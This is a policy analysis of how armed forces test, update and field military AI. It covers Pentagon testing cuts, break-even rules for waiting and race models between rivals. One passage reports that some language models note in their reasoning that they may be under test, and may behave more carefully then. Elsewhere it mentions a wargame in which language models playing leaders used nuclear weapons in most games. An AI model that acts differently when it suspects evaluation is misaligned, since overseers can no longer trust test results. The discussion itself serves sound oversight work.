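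Random trials tend to miss rare cases. A situation that arises once in 1,000 uses has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing in 299 trials. A barracks that has become a school might be such a case, so testers have to deliberately include such cases and report the results separately. Any failure at one of these sites could lead to the bombing of a school, but if the software fails on 20 of 100 of them, that adds only 0.02 percentage points to its overall failure rate.

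Enemies can deliberately create the cases a system gets wrong. Suppose the software mistakes an army truck for a bus only when the truck is under an unusual kind of netting, which happens once in 5,000 sightings. An enemy who discovers this will put the netting on every truck, and the software will then miss nearly all of them. To find such weaknesses, testers need people who try to defeat the system. Courtney recommends making these attacks a regular part of operational testing.

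Operators can catch a system's failures or, through automation bias, add to them. Tests should therefore include operators working at the pace planned for war, which takes more people and time than running recordings through a computer.

### What an update does to old evidence

After a system is updated, the existing test results come from a version that the force no longer uses. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete because generative models do so many tasks and change so often.

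How much of the old test evidence still applies depends on what changed. New colours on a map probably don't affect how well the software recognises targets, though they may affect how people read the screen. If the supplier replaces the language model, almost none of the old results apply.

The old test cases are still useful because testers can run them on both versions in an afternoon and check every case where the answers differ. But they become less informative with each release, as engineers learn which cases earlier versions failed and adjust the software to pass them. Courtney cites a Pentagon testing manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the data a contractor used for training. If a new model arrives every 60 days and testers run each one on 299 new cases, they need about 1,800 new cases a year.

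A supplier could also change a model after testing without telling anyone, and the test results might no longer apply. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The stated purpose is to protect troops who depend on the system, but the rule also helps agencies avoid relying on outdated test results.

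### Models that guess, and models that suspect a test

Language models often guess when they don't know an answer. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark from April 2025, on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, so a unit has to measure how often its current model guesses.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions about an enemy air base correctly. On the other 30, one model gives 18 wrong answers and declines to answer 12 times, while the other gives one wrong answer and declines 29 times. A test that counted only correct answers would rate them equal, but an intelligence officer with no other source would be much safer with the model that guesses less. A unit should also test again before switching models, because a new model with better overall scores may still give more wrong answers.

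Some models also write in their reasoning, before answering, that they may be in a test, for instance when a scenario seems contrived.

This does not prove that such a model behaves worse in real use. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it could look better than it is, even after 2,995 trials. Testers can reduce the problem by building test cases from real work and continuing to check the model's output once people are using it.

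### Fewer people to check the tests

The American armed services test their own weapons. A Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, according to a critical letter from Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

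In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, which then had 94 staff, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. On these figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and just under four in January. The increase was less than a third mainly because the office was overseeing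 92 fewer programmes.

Staff told GAO that they had been assigned programmes outside their expertise and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They would benefit from a larger office, but they also know the work best. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) expected weaker second opinions but thought safety might not suffer, since the services would still run the tests.

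The services can also choose a route with less oversight. According to the Office of Senator Warren, citing GAO, the Pentagon's testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the rapid pathway in February 2026. Staff worried that the services might use this pathway to avoid some tests. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the testing office has removed all its public reports from its website. This makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the services are avoiding tests.

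The division in charge of the military's responsible use of AI is even smaller. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes its task as speeding up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment and testing. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete.

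GAO also surveyed ten military organisations about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and that four said their offices had not identified operational risks. These ten cases cannot represent the department's uses of AI, which number at least 378. The survey dates from summer 2025, before Hegseth's January order, so it does not show what that order changed.

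### The Barrier Removal Board and the missed demonstrations

The Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the department's lack of testing capacity but call the removal of many old barriers "long overdue". Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. A standing procedure that let one service accept another's test results would save time on every project.

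The board can waive useful safeguards, not just paperwork. The rule that test data must be independent of training data comes from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive it. A contractor could then report excellent results on cases the model was trained on.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects and has not commented on the projects' status. Their article appears to be the only public account of the missed deadline. If it is right, the department has not yet shown that removing barriers produced the capabilities it wanted.

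### What the law and the directives still require

The board cannot waive an act of Congress, and a Pentagon board presumably cannot waive a president's order either.

| Source | What it requires | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| federal law on the test office | DOT&E approves operational test plans for major weapon programmes | no |
| 2026 defence authorisation act, section 904 | a budget request large enough for DOT&E to do its duties | no |
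| section 1512 | a policy on AI security and governance within 180 days, by mid-June 2026 | no |
| section 1533 | a team, by June 2026, to write a framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures | no |
| NSPM-11 | standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, by early October 2026 | presumably not |
| Directive 3000.09 | realistic testing of autonomous weapons before use | unclear, because it is department policy |

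It is unclear how many of these deadlines the department has met. NSPM-11 also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. The existing 2023 version requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt.

These duties may not cover a language model that helps planners choose targets, since it may be neither a major weapon programme nor an autonomous weapon. In that case, the assessment framework under section 1533 matters most. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. A programme office that wants to avoid the directive has a reason to describe its product as decision support.

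Readers disagree about whether NSPM-11 favors caution or speed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that it adds restraints to the usual call for faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry think it puts speed first, because it makes no office responsible for ensuring that AI is reliable and directs no funding to that work. They are right about the funding, but the memorandum requires named officials, including the Secretary of War, to produce test methods. It also includes plans for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

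### The case against the old procedures

The department has good evidence that its old procedures were slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. The department's policies for most weapons spending did not require testers to join early or to test in repeated rounds, even though faults cost the most to repair when testers find them at the end.

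Software approvals are slow too. Courtney found that getting permission to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, and that the Army may require a separate assessment for each setting. If the Air Force had certified AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would start again, with no obligation to read the Air Force's results. Some new tests would make sense because ships are different, but ignoring the existing data would not improve safety.

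This evidence supports removing queues and duplicated work more strongly than it supports testing less. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because the faults it reveals often come from unrealistic plans that managers made years earlier. Without the tests, a weapon would still have these faults, and troops would discover them.

Suppose an approval takes 120 days. Testers use the software for 15 of those days, and the application waits to be processed for the other 105. Eliminating the wait would save 105 days without losing any evidence from testing, while cancelling the tests would save at most 15 days and lose all of that evidence.

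Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 partly makes this distinction. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. The memorandum also calls for a single process that cuts network approvals from months to days or weeks, but only for "tested, validated systems". That limit is sensible if someone has the staff to do the testing.

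### A break-even rule for waiting

Officials can compare the two risks directly. More testing is worth the wait if:

*failures avoided × loss per failure > benefit lost by waiting*

Suppose a planning tool is worth 10 days of a planner's time each week. Delaying its use for four more weeks of testing would lose 40 days. The office expects the tests and the repairs that follow to cut the failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would prevent 15 failures over the next 1,000 uses. Waiting is worthwhile if the average failure loses the equivalent of more than about 2.7 days of a planner's time (40 divided by 15).

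The improvement is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows before testing how faulty the tool is. If the tests have only a one-in-three chance of leading to this improvement, waiting avoids five failures on average and the threshold rises to 8 units.

Early use can also reveal faults, which is the best argument for fielding quickly. If users notice the problem and engineers fix it after 200 uses, waiting avoids only three failures and the threshold rises to 13 units. This argument fails if users can't see the errors. Staff will probably notice a wrong date in a schedule within days, but they may never learn that an intelligence summary left out the most important report.

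Officials should also use the average loss per failure rather than the typical one. If 99 failures in 100 each cause a loss of one unit and the other causes a loss of 1,000, the average is about 11 units. Waiting would then be worthwhile in the original example, even though almost every failure is trivial.

### The rule applied to three systems

The rule gives different answers for an office assistant, an update to drone defences and a targeting aid. The figures here are invented.

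| System | Waiting loses | Testing avoids | Waiting pays if each failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| office assistant, 4 weeks of tests | 2,000 staff hours | 300 wrong answers | 6.7 staff hours |
| drone-defence update, 2 weeks | 6 more drones get through | 4 attacks on friendly aircraft | 1.5 drone hits |
| targeting aid, 4 weeks | 40 useful strikes | 15 strikes on wrong targets | 2.7 useful strikes |

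The office assistant saves a headquarters 500 hours a week. Testing would cut its error rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, preventing 300 errors over 20,000 uses. If staff can correct a typical error in 20 minutes, correcting those 300 would take 100 hours, far less than the 2,000 hours lost by waiting. Hegseth is right about this system, and the headquarters should start using it. But the headquarters should wait before using the same assistant to decide who gets a security clearance, because one wrong answer could take weeks to correct.

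The drone-defence case is harder to decide. Ten drones a week attack a base whose current software stops 60 per cent of them, and the update would stop 90 per cent. Each week of delay lets three more drones through. Testing the update first would reduce mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft from five to one per 1,000 flights. If those aircraft are cheap supply drones, the base should install the update now. If they are crewed helicopters, it should wait for the tests, or install the update now and require a person to approve every shot.

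How much testing to do before use also depends on where the base is. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum covers bases and critical infrastructure in the United States, where attacks are rarer than at the front and airliners may pass nearby. If no drones are attacking, waiting two weeks for testing does almost no harm.

The targeting example uses the same figures as the planning example, but they refer to strikes. The aid lets a headquarters make ten more useful strikes a week, so four weeks of tests would mean 40 fewer useful strikes but would prevent 15 on wrong targets. Fielding the aid at once makes sense only if one wrong strike does less harm than the loss of about three useful ones. That could be true if the wrong targets were empty sheds, but it is hard to defend that claim for buildings in towns after Minab, where a single error killed more than 150 people.

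Troops under fire may need the decision aid sooner, because a strike that destroys the guns shelling them can save lives within minutes. Commanders also have a legal duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, even if a calculation favours speed.

### Staged fielding, limited use and rollback

Officials usually have an option between full use today and none for a month. They can first run the new software alongside the existing process, without letting its output affect decisions. During the Iran campaign, which averaged 342 targets a day, a new targeting aid could have made 299 recommendations in less than a day. Analysts would still have needed weeks to establish which were right, and targets from the same database would not have been independent trials. But officials could have tried the software on real data without the risk of it causing a wrong strike.

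In the next stage, a few units use the system on tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to see. A targeting aid could start with missile launchers in open desert, while staff keep checking buildings the old way. Suppose a system has an undiscovered failure rate of 2 per cent. If the whole force uses it 100 times a day for 30 days, it will fail about 60 times. If one unit uses it ten times a day and stops at the first failure, it has an 87 per cent chance of seeing one within ten days.

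Commanders should decide beforehand which failures would make them stop using a system, because each failure is easy to explain away as it happens. They might suspend a system after two serious failures in its first 100 uses. That rule would suspend a system with a 5 per cent serious failure rate 96 per cent of the time, and would wrongly suspend one with a 0.5 per cent rate about 9 per cent of the time. A system with a 2 per cent rate would still pass about 40 per cent of the time, so passing this stage is not enough evidence to use a system for riskier work.

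Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works only if engineers have kept that version, the supplier still supports it, and crews have practised switching back. A ship that needs a satellite link to restore its old software may be unable to do so while the enemy is jamming communications. Rollback also cannot undo a missile strike or a leak of secret documents. The more serious and permanent the possible harm, the more evidence a force needs before first use.

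A unit also has to monitor its software's output for failures. Otherwise it will record none, and may take that as proof that the system is ready for the whole force.

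## Why rivals field systems before the evidence is in

When an armed force is deciding how long to test a new system, each extra week looks riskier if a rival may field something similar next month. The force usually can't see how fast the rival is moving or how thoroughly it tests. Part of the harm from an accident also falls on other people, as it did at Minab, where the dead were Iranian. Under these conditions, two cautious governments can both field systems they would have preferred to test for longer.

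### The security dilemma

In an invented example, two countries each have a new targeting system, which they can test for six months or field now. A country that fields its system while the other is still testing gains an advantage worth 5 points, and the other loses 5. Each system fielded untested also causes accidents that reduce each country's score by 2 points on average. The table shows one country's score.

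| | Rival tests | Rival fields now |
|---|---|---|
| **Country tests** | 0 | −7 |
| **Country fields now** | +3 | −4 |

A country scores 3 points more by fielding an untested system now than by testing it first, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both field untested systems and each scores −4, although each would have scored 0 if both had tested. If each country bore all the harm from its own system's accidents, the gain from fielding now would shrink from 3 points to 1.

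The pressure to field systems early is an example of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applies the idea to military AI. He recalls that in 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines turned out to be faster, "even if they're bad".

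The two countries could avoid fielding systems too early by agreeing that each will keep testing for as long as the other does, but each would need a way to tell if the other stopped. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software has been well tested. Defence officials therefore have to guess, and they will usually plan for the possibility that the rival has already fielded its system.

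### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that the model also applies to other technology races in which arriving first is a large advantage. It uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *µ* (mu).
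- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability, *c*, minus its level of precaution, *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Capabilities can differ by as much as *µ*, so when *µ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. If *µ* is 10, a team that goes from full precautions to none gains only 1 point, while the gap in capability can be as large as 10.

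Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1 ÷ *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because a working system is worth *e* more to the team if it is the team's own. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

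*s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. At this level of safety, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The other risks in this table also come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with *µ* = 1.

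| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, because losing to a rival hurts less. Extra teams raise the risk here, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about the safety of a system it may never get to use. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

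In one model of the race, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a different model and finds a more mixed result. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. Sharing this information is less risky than each state knowing only its own capabilities, except when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory.

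In both models, the shared information is about capability. The results are not evidence against a country showing a rival how carefully it tests, which it could do without revealing how good its system is. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can work out each other's safety from the formula, but real governments can't. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for the United States and China either, so the percentages are not estimates of any actual danger.

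### When a safer weapon raises the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses a model to show how making a weapon safer can increase the chance of a disaster. In the model, two states learn about a technology through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state may wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster in which both states suffer. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

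In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. If the powerful version of the technology has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each use, both states use it throughout the race. Between 17 and 20 per cent, they use it only if they draw level. Above 20 per cent, neither uses it until someone has mastered the technology. Cutting the risk from 21 per cent to 16 would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using a weapon they had been leaving alone. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

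The same thing could happen with an ordinary military system. Suppose autonomous software has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident in each operation, and commanders use it once a year. If engineers reduce that chance to 2 per cent and commanders respond by using the software ten times a year, the yearly chance of at least one accident rises from 5 per cent to about 18 per cent. If engineers reduce the chance per operation to 0.4 per cent instead, the yearly chance with ten uses is only about 4 per cent. A large improvement can outweigh the extra use, and even a small one reduces the total risk if commanders were already using the system as much as they could. For that reason, *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits its warning to cases where competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Bitter enemies are more likely to be deploying them already, so safer technology usually reduces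 the total risk between them.

In the model, the state most likely to cut corners is slightly behind, strongly averse to losing, and has a weapon that might just work. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is level with its rival can wait. If the state that is slightly behind catches up, the risk falls. Between less hostile rivals, the state that is behind holds back, and catching up makes the race riskier. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should help whichever side is behind, since reducing enmity may do more good.

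### Whether a military race has a winner

Both models end with one winner, and the loser never gets another turn. With most fielded military software, the side that falls behind can still recover. In Ukraine's drone war, each side has gained the advantage in turn. A force that tests an update for an extra month may be behind for that month and then catch up. Losing one round matters less than losing the whole race. In these models, that smaller loss has the same effect as lower enmity, and it should make both sides more careful. Stafford and colleagues accept that a race that ended only when one side gave up would be quite different from the one they model.

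But a force that continually fields updates takes a small risk each time. If each monthly update has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one such accident over five years is about 45 per cent.

Some wars may also be decided within weeks. If China invaded Taiwan, the side with better software that month might gain an advantage that no later update could reverse. Since nobody knows when such a war would start, planners can treat every month as the one that matters, which makes a continuing competition feel like a race with a finish line. This is probably the best argument for Hegseth's hurry, but it is weaker for the many systems, such as office assistants, that would not affect the war's outcome.

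### Pressure from inside one country

Officials can be under pressure to hurry even without a foreign rival, because their superiors see speed every month but may not see unreliability for years. Suppose an official can delay a tool for three months of tests, and the delay will appear in three monthly reports. If the official fields the tool untested, there may be a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident during a two-year posting, and investigators may need more than two years to find the cause. Fielding the tool untested is then better for the official's career, even if it is much worse for everyone else.

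Hegseth's orders strengthen this incentive because they tie rankings partly to speed and funding partly to measured use. A tester who finds a fault slows the project and reduces its use that month. If the tester prevents an accident, the project gets no credit because there is no event to count.

Suppliers have their own reasons to hurry. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, a company that spends 60 days on extra tests may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Scharre suggests that similar competition may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots. A visible failure would damage a supplier's reputation, but by then the government may already have paid for the product and come to depend on it.

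No public evidence yet shows how the 2026 metrics have affected testing, but an older programme shows that deadlines can cut testing short. According to the Government Accountability Office, schedule pressure led the developers of the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager later admitted that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests, though the deadline came from the budget rather than from a rival with a similar aircraft.

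A programme can be both slow and rushed. The Pentagon put the F-35 fighter into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's chief buyer later called "acquisition malpractice". Yet the aircraft took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment.

Militaries also tolerate more danger than most organisations. Scharre reports that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020. But institutions can choose to be strict, and the US Navy's submarine force has very few accidents thanks to a rigorous safety programme called SUBSAFE. A similar programme for targeting software would need people who have the authority to stop a release and can do so without harming their chances of promotion.

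### Horowitz's argument about speed

Fielding systems hastily is more dangerous when the systems themselves act quickly. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who helped run the nine-country study of automation bias, made this argument in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". He looked at two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over them, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

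Horowitz argues, according to Grauer's summary in *Article Review 137* (2020), that military officers dislike weapons they can't trust, but that their fear of what a rival is building may overcome that dislike and start an arms race. In a crisis, fast weapons give each side a reason to shoot first, though leaders may hesitate because they don't know whether their own weapons will work or how the enemy has programmed its weapons to respond. Horowitz thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to upset peacetime stability soon, but was less sure about the long term. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his related warning that fighting at machine speed can speed up defeat as well as victory.

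In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that a government expecting to lose a conventional war within hours might plan to launch its nuclear missiles as soon as it detects an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. He thinks the danger is greatest for countries that doubt they could still retaliate after a nuclear strike. Countries that are confident of retaliating can wait, and have less reason to automate anything risky.

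Speed can also help to prevent a war. Software that recognises a missile launch two minutes sooner gives a president two more minutes to think, which makes a mistaken launch less likely. A missile that arrives two minutes sooner has the opposite effect, but a single figure for "decision speed" does not distinguish between the two.

### Two fast systems in one crisis

Two systems can produce a crisis together even if each works as its designers intended. Suppose that two countries fly armed drones near a disputed island, and that each country's software is programmed to keep its patrol 20 per cent larger than the other's. One side has 10 drones, so the other sends 12, and the first answers with about 14. After ten responses, the larger patrol has 62. If people take a day over each decision, the governments have ten days to talk before the patrol reaches that size, but if software responds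 every ten seconds, they have only 100 seconds.

Testers would probably not find this problem by examining either program alone, because each behaves sensibly against an opponent that doesn't react, and the patrols grow only when the two programs respond to each other. Speed removes the time in which somebody could stop the escalation, but it doesn't cause it. If each side instead kept its patrol 20 per cent smaller than the other's, ten responses would reduce the patrol to a single drone, however quickly the software worked.

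Scharre points to financial markets, where programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to sudden price collapses. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt two armed forces. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, provided a similar check on his own when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. He judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. He could do that only because the procedure gave him time to question the warning.

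Wargames offer some evidence about how such crises might develop. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games.

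These results show that something can happen but are poor evidence of how often it would. Players may take risks in a wargame that they would refuse in office, because nobody dies. Organisers also choose the crisis, and a more provocative one will produce more escalation. Payne's models acted as heads of government, which is a different job from controlling a patrol or ranking targets. Horowitz says that no empirical evidence settles whether AI makes nuclear war more likely.

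### Reasons to doubt the race

Scharre himself argues that "there is no AI arms race". He follows the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, when 4 or 5 per cent is normal. In fiscal year 2020 the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development for defence, roughly 0.7 per cent of its military budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

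The spending figure is six years old, so it can't show whether today's budgets meet Wallace's test. Scharre objects to the term "arms race" more than he disputes the danger. He accepts that countries may cut back on testing out of fear of each other, and that they may compete in speed as predators and prey do, both getting faster without either gaining an advantage. He wants leaders to stop talking about an arms race partly because such talk encourages other countries to take shortcuts. Hegseth's talk of a race is a clear example of what Scharre wants leaders to avoid.

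A stronger objection is that commanders don't want weapons that fail. Horowitz writes that "militaries want their systems to work," and notes that the difficulty of checking AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. This self-interest does protect against failures that troops can see, such as a drone that crashes or attacks its own side, but less well against errors they can't see, such as an outdated record of a building. It is also weaker because the people who decide when to field a system often don't have to rely on it themselves.

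China also may not be racing in the way many Americans assume. The US National Security Commission on AI predicted that China and Russia would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States. But the Chinese military's writers worry about unreliable AI and insist on human command. Their articles don't prove that Chinese units are careful, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that China is careless. That assumption is risky because it gives American officials a reason to hurry, and seeing them hurry gives Chinese officials a reason to do the same.

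The best reason to field systems quickly is that falling behind in a real war can be disastrous. If enemy jamming is bringing down every drone, a unit may be right to install an update that engineers finished that morning.

The argument is weaker in peacetime. Scharre describes how the countries that industrialised early came to dominate the world, with Europeans occupying or controlling more than 80 per cent of its land by 1914. That advantage built up over many decades. That history is a good reason to adopt AI widely, but it doesn't show that a country would lose its position by spending a month on testing.

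### Ways to ease the pressure

Governments can make a race less dangerous without fully trusting each other, and they could start by being more open about testing. Scharre recommends that countries explain how they test their systems and spend visibly on testing them well, because spending is more convincing than a promise. By that standard, the United States recently sent the wrong signal when it cut the staff of its testing office and removed the office's reports from public view.

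Allies could agree on common test standards first. They already share data and weapons, and accepting each other's test results would save time and reassure outsiders. Sharing methods with a rival is harder. If an American technique made a dangerous Chinese weapon slightly safer, risk compensation could lead China to field it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a technique until they can reduce the risk substantially.

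Incident channels deal with what happens after something goes wrong. If one country's drone fires on another country's ship, the second country needs to know whether someone ordered the attack. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The new agreement would give countries a forum for sharing information about the military AI they deploy. A government can pretend that a deliberate attack was a malfunction, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence they would show each other, such as the drone's records.

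The number of drones around the island multiplies within 100 seconds, too fast for a telephone call to stop it, so each country would need limits in its own software. If the software needed a person's approval to send more than 20 drones, it would stop at the fourth response, after 40 seconds. A country can adopt such a limit alone, and the limit interrupts the escalation even if the other side has none. However, an enemy who learned of the limit could send 40 drones at once and gain a brief advantage.

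Limits on a particular use of military AI are easier to agree on than general limits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries had an obvious interest in that, and neither had to give up a weapon it was relying on.

Broader bargains are also possible in theory. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact would be self-enforcing because each side would lose by breaking it. The United States is moving in the other direction, however, and tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week that Trump and Xi met in November 2026.

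### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026, the first during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, economic officials talked in New York about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

Both governments then published short statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both statements describe a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, but the wording differs slightly. The White House said the two countries had "established" the dialogue, which would meet "by" November, while China said they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in" November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"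 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) calls it by its American name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (China Military, 2026) gives the full Chinese list. The AI item does not define an incident, name anyone to run the channel or set a response time. Separately, the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on preventing and communicating in crises "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details". The list does not include human control of weapons, although *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control.

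The subject came up again in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 20 November that the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act by itself in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters story). Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports a more general Chinese version, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

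| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | established, to meet by November | agreed, to meet in November | a sentence or two from each side |
| Incident channel | agreed | agreed | one sentence from each side |
| Military crisis memorandum | work to speed up | to conclude as soon as possible | a promise to write one |
| People in military AI decisions | always involved | AI under human control in general | none on military decisions |

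Bessent's account contains two different commitments. If people must take part in every military decision that uses AI, a ship's computer could not fire at incoming missiles automatically. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a president could approve a war and let software choose the next 1,000 targets. The narrower rule would have changed nothing at Minab, because people had decided to start the campaign. The broader rule might also have been satisfied there, if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision.

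No written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Outsiders can check that officials made these statements, but not whether either military has changed anything. Satellites cannot show whether a person approved a strike, and neither side is likely to open its targeting records to the other.

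The incident channel would be easier to check, because each government could place an unannounced call to the other every month and publish how long the answer took.
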